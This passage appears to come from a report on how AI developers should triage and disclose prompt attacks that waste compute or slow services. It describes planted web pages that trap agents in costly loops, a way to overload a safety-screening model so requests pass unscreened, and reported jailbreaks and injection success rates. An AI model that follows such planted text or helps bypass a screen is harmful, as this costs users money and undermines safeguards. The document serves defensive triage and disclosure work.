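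A version of Report B that did only financial harm may not qualify for a CVE because, according to NVD, the CVE programme requires a flaw to affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Without a CVE, the flaw also gets no score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days (Resilient Cyber, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, 2026).

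Version 2 of CVSS, from 2007, let an organisation adjust a score for *collateral damage potential*, which could include its own financial loss, but version 3 dropped this metric. *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and Its Applicability* lists it among the "environmental" metrics, which depend on where the flawed system runs.

A score can reasonably leave money out, because the same flaw can cost one company ten dollars and another a million, and token prices can change overnight while the flaw stays the same. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 specification places both monetary losses and the number of customers affected outside the system's scope. Losses and customer numbers are two of the most useful facts about Report B, so a developer has to record them separately.

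### Version 4.0 and local adjustments

Version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, replaces the formula with scores based on experts' rankings of groups of similar flaws. For the three attacks in the table above, its calculator gives 8.7, 7.1 and 5.3. Report C at its worst therefore moves from Medium to High only because the version changed, so anyone who quotes a score should name the version.

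Sophos's guide to version 4.0 lists separate base metrics for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. The new version still has no metric for money.

Version 4.0 also has optional *supplemental* metrics, which record, for example, whether an attacker can automate the attack and whether the system recovers by itself. Microsoft gives recovery a lot of weight when it rates denial-of-service flaws in Windows, and knowing about it would help a triager assess Report C. But the supplemental metrics don't change the final score, according to FIRST's user guide (2023).

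The environmental metrics change the score, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends using them. In version 3.1, an organisation can multiply the availability number by 1.5 if an outage would be especially harmful, or by 0.5 if it would matter little. Report C's score rises from 6.5 to 8.3 for a hospital that relies on an AI service for drug information, because the impact becomes 6.42 × 0.84. It falls to 4.7 for a hobbyist's chatbot. Both may be customers of the same AI developer, which can give the report only one place in its queue.

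### Two scales built for jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It rates jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks, from CJS-0 (Informational) to CJS-4 (Critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score four things:

- Capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
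- Breadth, or how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores sets the starting level, as SecurityBrief UK explains. Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated Informational.

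Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would get a zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the attacker gains nothing from having the model find it.

This rule makes Reports A, B and C all Informational, because none of them gets the model to help with a cyberattack. The other three scores don't affect the ranking, although Report B might do well on two of them, since copying a working page takes no skill.

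Under Anthropic's definition, an attacker's capability gain has to come from what the model produces. In Report B the model produces a correct answer for its owner, so the attack doesn't qualify, although one could argue that spending strangers' money through a web page is itself a new capability. Stretching the definition to cover this would make the scale less useful for its main purpose of letting developers and governments discuss dangerous jailbreaks in the same terms.

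One reason Anthropic gives for raising a jailbreak's level is that it becomes materially worse when combined with other open flaws. This could matter for availability attacks, but it isn't clear whether reviewers can raise a finding's level after the zero rule has stopped the scoring.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a similar draft in November 2026. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the result. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet and is taking comments until 21 December. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different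 jailbreaks.

The Forum is clearer than Anthropic about what a zero means. A flaw that scores zero may still be harmful, and the developer should handle it under its usage policies and ordinary security ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model launch a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a website with traffic from many machines. This adds little to what an attacker can already buy on the black market, so the gain is zero unless the model makes the attack better. An attack on the AI service itself, rather than on somebody else's website, would get a zero for the same reason.

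The Forum's approach works well for Report C, because CVSS can rate a slowdown, but it gives no useful rating for Report B. The jailbreak framework would refer Report B to the ordinary security ratings, and the report would score 0 on CVSS because the victims lost only money.

### A score for prohibited content

The bounty programme 0DIN uses its own formula to rank jailbreaks, and 0DIN says it receives hundreds of submissions a month. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the formula as

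JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV and BM are the shares of tested vendors and tested models that the technique affects. RT, or retargetability, is the share of prohibited subjects on which it works. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the prohibited output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, and works on two of three subjects with 80% output quality, scores 6.95.

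All five of 0DIN's standard tests check for prohibited content. Four test whether the model gives instructions for making methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent or weaponised anthrax, and the fifth tests whether it reproduces the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. To qualify for a bounty, the output must score at least 80% on the Harry Potter test or 70% on one of the others.

An availability attack can't score well under 0DIN's formula. Suppose a planted puzzle makes every model from every vendor waste tokens. BV and BM are both 1, but no subject is prohibited and there is no prohibited output to grade, so RT and FD are 0. The score is 4.0 at most, and a stricter reader would give it 0 because no model counts as affected. The score would be the same whether each visit wasted ten cents or a hundred dollars. The formula works as intended, but 0DIN would need a separate measure,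 such as extra billed tokens per request, to rank reports of wasted computing.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) comes closer. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the latest AIVSS draft to 19 March 2026. OWASP lists two availability attacks on agents among the risks it covers: making an agent call an expensive tool over and over, and trapping it in a loop of ever-growing tasks.

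The score starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds an uplift for the agent's design, on the reasoning that a flaw does more damage in a system that can plan and act. The triager gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits, such as whether it can act without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. For autonomy, an agent gets 1 if it changes important systems by itself and 0 if it always waits for a person.

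This makes sense for Report B, since an agent that can take 200 steps unsupervised can waste much more than a chatbot that answers once. But the ten traits describe the agent rather than the attack, so an agent would get the same uplift for a page that wastes 50 cents as for one that wastes $50. If the victims lose only money, the CVSS part is 0, and any score above 0 comes from the agent's design. The system has a factor for mitigations, so a sensible limit on steps could presumably lower the score.

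Finders may also cite Unbounded Consumption, an entry in OWASP's list of top AI risks, to show what kind of flaw they have found. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that the 2025 edition widened an older denial-of-service entry to include running up costs. But the entry describes a whole class of risk and doesn't rate individual flaws, so its place in the list doesn't show how serious a particular prompt is.

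The next table applies all these rules to the three reports. None of the organisations has ruled on such cases, so the entries are interpretations.

| System | Report A: own session | Report B: planted page | Report C: shared slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 0 | 0 if victims only pay more, 6.5 if they lose access | 4.3 if the service slows, 6.5 if it stops |
| CVSS 4.0 | 0 | 0 or 7.1, on the same test | 5.3 or 7.1, on the same test |
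| Anthropic's CJS | Informational | Informational | Informational |
| Forum's framework | Zero, then ordinary rules | Zero, then ordinary rules | Zero, then ordinary rules |
| 0DIN's JEF | 0 | 0, or up to 4.0 on a loose reading | 0, or up to 4.0 on a loose reading |
| OWASP's AIVSS | CVSS 4.0 score of 0, and no agent to add to it | CVSS 4.0 score plus an uplift for the agent | CVSS 4.0 score, with an uplift only if an agent is involved |

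### Should these reports have their own queue?

An AI developer could send every availability report to a separate, low-priority queue. The best argument for doing so is that triagers' time is scarce and other reports matter more, such as those about universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful subjects. A developer can't take back attack instructions that its model has already given out, whereas it can refund a customer for wasted compute. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. One recent universal jailbreak got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

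A separate queue would also send these reports to people who understand them. An engineer who runs the servers can often tell from the logs whether a prompt did anything unusual, and someone in billing can tell who paid. If the same few people see every such report, they will notice sooner when 50 prompts exploit the same missing limit.

The need for specialists is a reason to separate these reports, but not to put them last. A low-priority queue can easily stop moving. If a team can handle 40 reports a week and receives 45 higher-priority ones every week, it will never open the low-priority ones. AI now finds so many real flaws that this could happen even at a large company.

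A queue for everything that wastes tokens would also mix very different cases. The puzzle that makes a user's own session run long in Report A could be identical to the puzzle on the page in Report B, but only the second costs strangers money. According to Kumari, Microsoft advises judging a jailbreak incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique. Resilient Cyber similarly says that jailbreaks matter much more in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

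Reports of attacks with many victims are the most likely to be mishandled in a low-priority queue. Planted text can reach customers of several AI developers at once, as the tests in *OverThink* showed, and none of those customers has to make a mistake. Each extra step an agent takes multiplies the cost. An outage can also harm some customers much more than others. A finder may not know that a hospital uses the service, so a problem that seems minor in the report can be serious.

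A separate queue is therefore a good idea if someone first checks each report for harm to other people. That check is much quicker than reproducing an attack. At five minutes per report, a triager could sort about 100 in a working day.

### A triage order

A short series of questions would suit these reports better than another numerical score. In ordinary security, CVSS scores have turned out to be a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since stopped using the scores to set patching deadlines for federal agencies. It now uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree whose questions lead to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or only monitoring it.

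The order below combines the rules and measurements discussed so far. No developer or standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether two triagers using it would reach the same result.

1. Check whether anyone other than the sender loses money or service. If nobody does, close the report or treat it as an ordinary bug.
2. Repeat the test with the limits that customers have by default. If these keep the cost close to that of an ordinary demanding request, treat the report as an ordinary bug.
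3. Work out the amplification, here meaning the victims' extra cost for each dollar the attacker spends. For a shared service, also compare the computing time of a hostile request with that of an ordinary one.
4. Estimate the reach, which is the number of requests a day that the attack would affect. Multiply this by the extra cost of each to get the daily loss.
5. Check what remains after the attacker stops, such as a page that stays online, a bill or a used-up monthly allowance.
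6. Look for other open flaws that would remove a limit or spread the attack further, and rank the combination.

A report that gets past the second step goes into the normal security queue. It becomes urgent if the attack can shut out other customers, or if the daily loss exceeds a limit the developer set in advance, say $1,000. A borderline report can move up if the effects last, or down if amplification is low, because the attacker would then have to spend almost as much as the victims lose.

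The ranking of **Report A** ends at the first step if the user pays for the tokens. On a free plan the developer pays, so the second step applies. If the plan's usage limit stops the session after one long answer, the loss is at most about $4, and an ordinary bug ticket is enough. But if the finder also knows how to open 1,000 free accounts automatically, the two flaws together could cost the developer $4,000, and the sixth step would make the combination urgent. The developer would probably fix the account flaw first.

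**Report B** passes the first step easily. At the second, a default limit of 20,000 output tokens per job would cut the extra cost per visit from $3.80 to 60 cents. Without such a limit, 264 affected visits would add more than $1,000 a day. The page's author pays nothing per visit, so amplification gives no reason to lower the priority, and the page continues to cause charges without any further effort from its author.

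The number of affected visits depends heavily on the model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports prompt injection tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If those rates held for Report B, 10,000 visits a day would cost $874 with the first model and about $35,800 with the second. A page that only wastes tokens could succeed more or less often than the injections tested, and it may not get 15 attempts, so a developer should test the page on its own model before relying on anyone else's figure.

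So Report B is urgent if the page is live and popular, or if a similar page could easily become so. If the finder has only shown the effect on a private page, and the developer's traffic data suggest few visits, the report can wait in the normal queue. CVSS would score both versions 0 as long as the agents kept working.

The attack in **Report C** also harms other people, but the second step could completely change the report's priority. A limit on output tokens per minute might stop the attack, and the developer can check by repeating the test on an isolated copy of its service.

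If ordinary customers hardly notice the attack, the report goes to the ordinary bug queue. If they wait noticeably longer but still get answers, the report can go to the normal security queue, because the attacker usually pays for the tokens and the service recovers when the attack stops. If a few accounts can shut everyone out, the report is urgent however much the attacker pays. The same prompts could therefore be an ordinary bug for a large provider and an emergency for a hospital that runs its own model on one server.

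The attack in Report C could also disable a safeguard. Suppose a service uses a small separate model to screen requests for dangerous content, and lets a request through if that model takes too long to answer. An attacker who overloads the screening model would then get requests through unscreened. The developer should rank that combination as a jailbreak, using Anthropic's scale or the Forum's.

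## Who should be told, and when should details be published?

Suppose the finder in Report B tried the same web page on agents from four developers, and all four wasted money on it. The finder could tell one developer, tell all four, give the report to a coordinator, or publish it. In ordinary software security, finders usually report privately and publish after the fix. This practice suits prompt attacks less well, because the people losing money can often protect themselves before a fix exists.

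### The finder's options

Telling only one developer takes the least work, but developers don't normally pass reports on, so the other three developers' customers would probably still be paying.

To tell all four companies, the finder has to fill in four forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems that receive reports about AI. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53, and only three of the systems let the finder stay anonymous. The finder also has to agree on a publication date with each company. If one company publishes early, the others lose their embargo too. If one never answers, the finder has to decide how long the rest should wait. Giving all four the same date in the first message avoids most of this.

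A coordinator such as CERT/CC can take over the correspondence and the schedule, which helps most when a company doesn't reply. Publishing the details reaches everyone at once. That includes small companies that run their own models, which the finder could never list in full, but it also includes attackers.

If a hostile page is already live, the finder should also tell the company that hosts it. The host can take the page down the same day, without waiting for an AI developer to change a model. Similarly, the operator of a directory of agent tools can remove a malicious one. The attacker can post another copy, but the first one no longer harms its victims.

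### Which details each audience needs

| Audience | Useful details | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of affected models and agents | The exact text, the product and settings, all billed tokens, the logs | Other companies' private data |
| A coordinator | Which products the finder tested, who already knows, the planned publication date | Customers' private data |
| The host of a page or tool | Its address and what it does to agents | Other versions of the attack |
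| Customers who pay for usage | The product and dates affected, the signs on a bill, the limit that helps | The working text |
| People who run their own servers | The software versions affected, the setting to change | The working text |
| Other researchers | The method, the comparison with normal use, the success rate | Text that still works on unfixed products |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a report needs more than the model's name. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Any of these could determine whether a limit applies. Most reporting forms ask only for the model, so a finder should add the version, mode and means of access.

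Recipients also said they need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. Only CERT's and Google's forms include this question. The answer belongs in the first line of any report, because a triager needs it to judge how much time is left.

Customers need much less detail, and they can act without seeing the hidden text. A notice could name the affected agent and state that some web pages have made it use up to 20 times its normal tokens since a given date. It could add that a limit of 10,000 output tokens per job would prevent most of the loss.

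### Publish early or wait?

The argument for publishing early is that waiting costs money. In the earlier example, a company whose agents read the page on all 10,000 daily jobs loses $15,200 a day, which comes to $106,400 over a seven-day embargo and about $1.37 million over 90 days. A customer who knows about the problem can set a limit within minutes. The harm is also easier to reverse than that of most security flaws, because a developer can refund the money.

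The case for an embargo is that anyone can paste a published prompt into a web page, whereas someone who reads about a flaw in a DNS program still has to build the attack. A general fix may also take months if it means training a model to ignore pointless problems, and many more people may use the prompt if it is public during that time.

Some rough arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Each affected job in Report B costs an extra $1.52, and a limit of 10,000 output tokens would cut that to 32 cents. If a share q of customers set that limit after reading the news, the average extra cost per affected job becomes

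1.52 − 1.20q

Publication reduces the total loss only if the number of affected jobs grows by a factor of less than 1.52 / (1.52 − 1.20q).

| Share of customers who set the limit | Growth in affected jobs that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| All | 4.75 times |
| Half | 1.65 times |
| One in ten | 1.09 times |

If only one customer in ten reacts, a 9% rise in attacks cancels the benefit. Many customers never read security notices, so publishing the full text early would probably do more harm than good. A warning without the text protects customers just as well and helps copycats much less. It gives them only a small hint, because research papers already describe this kind of attack in detail.

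Report C, in which short prompts slow a shared service, is different because customers can't limit other people's requests. A warning would let customers arrange a backup, but it would also tell attackers that the service is fragile. The case for an embargo is therefore stronger, at least for a service that only its developer can fix. But people who run the same model on their own servers can lower the maximum answer length as soon as they hear of the problem.

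For Report B, a general warning should come out within days, and the working prompt should be published much later, if at all. For Report C, the finder should normally wait to publish until the developer has added a limit or the agreed period has run out. If attackers are already using either prompt, secrecy protects fewer people and the warning becomes more urgent.

### The 2026 argument over embargoes

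Maintainers of open-source software have been having a similar argument about ordinary flaws. In April, Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote to the public mailing list oss-security about a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* raised the possibility of assuming that others could easily find any flaw found this way, and giving up on embargoes for such flaws.

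The next day, Stanley gave the reasons. The projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, but with so many private reports to manage, they were accidentally breaking more of them. Developers were also using public AI services to write fixes for secret flaws, which might expose the details. And many more people can help with a fix if the report is public from the start.

Colleagues had given Stanley several reasons to keep embargoes. Some business contracts promise that an AI service won't learn from a customer's prompts. Even without such a promise, new data took about six months to reach the public models, which is longer than any of the projects' embargoes. Using a model to search for flaws is also slow and expensive, so arguing that someone else could find the same flaw only amounts to arguing that anyone can find anything with enough time and money. Stanley decided to keep embargoes but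 use them only where necessary.

Willy Tarreau (2026), who works on the Linux kernel's security rules, went further in the same thread. Tarreau had already begun releasing fixes immediately with unneeded details removed, believing that embargoes "now play against security" because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. An attacker doesn't need the best model, since a small one will find the same flaw after enough attempts.

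Some evidence supported this. Bachmeyer (2026) recalled that Clemens Lang, from the cryptography team for Red Hat's Linux system, had described seeing the same issue reported more than once. Coopersmith (2026) wrote that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and three DNS programs seemed to agree with Stanley's first thought. The developers of two of those programs, BIND and Unbound, were among those who had kept KeyTrap secret.

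Others wanted a middle course. ROI AI, a company that had reported about a dozen flaws in the cloud software OpenStack, thought it reasonable to work on a fix in public without the sensitive details, but careless to publish the reports themselves. In an earlier message, reproduced in ROI AI (2026), the company argued for shorter periods of exposure because attackers can use the same tools. In a reply also included there, Markus Klyver added that duplicate reports are useful because they show how easily people find a flaw.

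Walton (2026) noted that Anthropic had suggested maintainers use models to sort reports and remove duplicates, but warned that a project needs thorough tests before it relies on those models.

The Linux kernel's developers made this middle course a rule in May, in changes that *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026) describes. The kernel's *Security bugs* page says that anyone who finds a flaw with AI must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. But the finder should not publish the *reproducer*, the code that triggers the flaw, and should offer it to maintainers privately.

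For flaws that aren't public, the kernel team will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. That period starts only when the fix is ready, so it doesn't limit how long a flaw can stay secret while someone works on it. A finder who wants to use the seven-day limit for Report B should count from the day of the report, because otherwise a developer with no fix would never have to warn anyone.

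The kernel's split between the flaw and the reproducer suits prompt attacks well. Customers benefit from knowing the flaw, which is that an agent has no sensible limit. The reproducer is the puzzle, and knowing it mostly helps attackers and the people writing the fix.

The argument about rediscovery also applies here, although people who search for wasteful prompts will usually find different texts that exploit the same missing limit, whereas people who scan the same code may find the same line. Searching for prompts is also much cheaper. In *ThinkTrap*, a working prompt cost only a few cents to find, so the objection that rediscovery is expensive has little force here. Keeping one prompt secret slows down an unskilled copycat but won't stop anyone willing to run a search.

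Developers of hosted AI models can lower a limit on their own servers without publishing the change, so they can act on the first day of an embargo without revealing the flaw. Open-source maintainers lack this advantage because attackers can read a published fix and work out the flaw from it.

### Confidentiality terms

Some programmes don't let finders publish. Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, an AI safety research programme, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, describe the problem in AI Frontiers, where they discuss jailbreaks that could help someone build biological, chemical or similar weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of these jailbreaks, but only from people they have accepted and who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid publishing even resolved flaws without the company's consent. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions,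 findings, and communications."

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that companies need time to fix a dangerous jailbreak before anyone describes it in public. But they argue that a disclosure ban with no end date mainly protects the companies' reputations. They also say it's unclear whether someone who has signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) may tell a second developer about the same jailbreak. They would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The NDA would allow disclosure to governments and other affected developers from the start.

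An availability report normally goes to another programme, so these particular terms may never apply to it. Similar terms would still be harder to justify for Report B than for a weapons jailbreak, because the model's output is harmless and secrecy would hide the problem from the people paying the bills. Before signing any terms, a finder should check whether they allow warning customers and contacting other developers.

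Other arrangements are more open. Anthropic also has an unpaid programme through which anyone can report cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to tell other affected companies. The Linux kernel's security team can't sign NDAs because it isn't a formal body. Anthropic could apply its open programme's terms unchanged to availability reports, because nothing in them is specific to cyberattacks.

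### Coordinators and proposed clearinghouses

CERT/CC has coordinated software vulnerability reports since 1988. It accepts reports about any company's products and lets finders stay anonymous. It is a good choice when an availability attack comes from shared software or when several agents lack the same limit. But it depends on vendors to cooperate, and a vendor that regards a larger bill as normal use may still decline to fix anything.

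Longpre and colleagues built the FLARE-AI reporting system to remove the repeated paperwork. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. A short report has six required fields, and a detailed one has up to 30.

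The finder can then download the report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators and incident databases. FLARE-AI sends the report to all the chosen recipients in a format their software can read. It doesn't keep a central copy, so the finder controls who receives the report.

Of these arrangements, FLARE-AI fits Report B best. It accepts any kind of flaw, so reporters don't have to argue that a large bill counts as a jailbreak. Its list of flaw types draws on OWASP's, which includes unbounded consumption. An accountant who notices a strange invoice could fill in the six fields. Longpre and colleagues developed the system with comments from 49 people at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

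They haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also warn that people could abuse the routing if it lacks access controls. Someone can use it to send a false report to 20 companies at once, and triagers already get too many false reports.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group behind one of the draft jailbreak scales, has an agreement under which its member companies share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it routinely for jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it. Members could also use it to warn each other about a planted page within hours. However, the agreement doesn't cover developers outside the group, such as makers of open-source agents and universities with their own servers, who may need the warning just as much.

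The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would put the US government in charge of jailbreak disclosure. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) responds to an episode in June, when officials heard that researchers had jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then cut off public access entirely. CNAS wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing each attack, testing it on models across the industry, rating its severity and authorising publication.

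Testing on many models would help with Report B, because the finder may not be able to afford it. The rest of the plan is far more than these attacks need. CNAS would rate a jailbreak by how many subjects it works on, whether it works in long agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people can use it. A planted page might rate highly on agent tasks and on how many people can use it, but it produces no dangerous material. Requiring an intelligence agency's permission to tell customers about a spending limit would only delay the warning. CNAS also lists cutting off access to the model as a response, which would cause a bigger outage than most availability attacks.

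Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse instead. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one published standard, notify every affected developer at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the developers provide, and report how long each company took to fix its flaws.

Simultaneous notice and published repair times would be just as useful for availability attacks. Other parts, such as checking finders' identities and consulting outside specialists about the model's output, make sense only for weapons. Neither step is worth the delay for Report B. A clearinghouse that took reports of availability attacks would need a lighter procedure for them, and its contact list would have to include web hosts and the makers of agent tools.

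Report C usually needs fewer recipients. If the slowdown depends on how one company runs its servers, the finder can tell that company and bring in CERT/CC only if it doesn't respond. If the cause is a program that many companies use, the finder should tell the program's maintainers first.

### When does a flaw get a CVE?

vLLM is such a program, a free one that companies use to run language models on their own servers. In April 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2298* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, described how one request could crash it. vLLM didn't limit how many alternative answers a request could ask for, and it copied the request in memory for each one. The flaw, CVE-2026-34756, affects every version from 0.1.0 up to but not including 0.19.0.

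The process was quick and conventional. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34756* (2026) shows that GitHub reserved the number on 30 March and published the record on 6 April. An operator can check the installed version, upgrade to 0.19.0 and know that this flaw is fixed. According to OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528*, exposed systems include public vLLM servers and services that pass requests to vLLM without checking their contents or limiting their rate.

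OSV scores the vulnerability 6.5 (Medium), which assumes that the attacker has an account, but the description refers to an attacker who hasn't logged in. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, that would raise the score to 7.5 (High).

Another vLLM flaw shows why operators may want a notice before a patch is available. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-9540*, a working attack on version 0.19.0 was public before the proposed fix had been accepted. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* page, written for customers who get vLLM in its products, rates the flaw Moderate and suggests restricting network access as a stopgap.

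Customers of a hosted model, by contrast, can't see which version of the serving software handles their requests. They would learn from a CVE for Report C that a problem existed, but they would have nothing to install.

That doesn't rule out a CVE. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organisations that assign CVE numbers, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. A CNA may not refuse a number solely because a product is AI or runs in the cloud. For a product that exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must add a tag to the record and can use dates as well as version numbers to identify what was affected.

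A CNA should normally assign a number if there is reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product is within its scope. A finder's decision to publish can therefore strengthen the case for a number. The CNA should also publish the flaw if the potential harm is significant, or if anyone other than the supplier has to act or assess the risk.

Several of the rules bear on availability attacks:

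- A loss of availability counts as a security impact, but simply flooding a service with traffic normally doesn't make a vulnerability. A missing common defence against a flood may be one.
- Unsafe default settings should normally count. If a supplier changes a default in order to remove a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that there was one.
- Getting past a filter that everyone knows to be imperfect normally doesn't count.
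- Flaws that a supplier can fix independently of each other get separate numbers, so puzzles that exploit the same missing limit would share one.
- If several products have the same problem but don't share the faulty code, each should get its own number.

Report A doesn't qualify because nobody loses any security. Report C could qualify if a few short prompts can exhaust the service, since that isn't a flood and limiting output is a common defence. OpenAI is itself a CNA, and its policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers outside reports of flaws that could compromise the availability of its systems.

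Report B is easiest to argue if the agent is a program that customers install and that has no default step limit. The supplier can then release a version with a safer default, which customers have to install. If the only effect is a larger bill, the finder would need to show a breach of some security policy. The case would be stronger if the agent ignored a spending limit its owner had set than if the owner had set none.

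The working group that advises the CVE Program on AI has reached a similar view. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) heard that most problems arise in the applications around models, and that the group had drafted guidance on when to assign CVE numbers for AI products. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a number for a model usually helps nobody, because it only restates a weakness all models share. A number for the program that lets the model run without limits identifies something a person can change.

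This is a good rule for Report B, and it can cover attacks that arrive through a prompt. In October 2026, GitLab, which makes software for managing code, fixed a flaw in how one of its products builds prompts. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* page lists the flaw as CVE-2026-96893, with the affected versions. The page has only 19 entries, so there are few precedents.

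A developer can't block a CVE by ignoring the finder. If a flaw is public and the responsible CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, have another CNA assign the number. The August rules also require every CNA to accept requests without terms that would restrict publication. A CNA that doesn't do this loses its right to decide first, so a developer can't make a bounty's NDA the only way to request a CVE.

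AI companies may soon be more closely involved under the US cybersecurity agency's plans, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. But the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* concerns flaws that AI companies find in other people's software, and sets no new rules for flaws in their own models.

### Do developers have to tell the authorities?

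Four laws could require a company to report a security problem. The duty falls on companies and not on the finder.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of software and hardware products | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours |
| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Providers of important services, including cloud computing | A significant incident | 24 hours |
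| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The **Cyber Resilience Act** is the law most likely to cover Report B. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a cyber threat includes anything that could adversely affect a system's users. A large bill fits that wording better than it fits CVSS, so the maker of an installed coding agent might have to report a live page that exploits the agent.

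The duty begins only when the maker has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A finder's test on a private page doesn't count. The maker must then also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk. EU law therefore already favours warning customers early when an attack is live.

It is less clear whether the Act applies to Report C. The Act covers products, but generally not services that people reach only through a website. It does cover remote computing if an app's maker is responsible for that computing and the app can't perform one of its functions without it. The model behind a developer's own phone app could meet both conditions.

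The **NIS2 Directive** suits Report C better. Under a 2024 implementing regulation, a cloud provider's incident is significant if it makes the service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or limits it for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. A hosted model may well be a cloud service under the directive, although the definition dates from before hosted models were common. A slowdown that engineers stop within ten minutes wouldn't meet either test.

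Report B usually falls outside NIS2. An incident has to compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, and an agent that finishes its work at 20 times the cost compromises none of these. If the extra spending reaches a cap and stops the victim's own service, a company covered by the directive may have to report the outage.

The **AI Act** has a higher threshold. It defines a serious incident as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An ordinary slowdown doesn't qualify, and a refundable bill is at best a weak example of harm to property. Report C could qualify if a hospital's drug-information service failed and a patient died as an indirect result.

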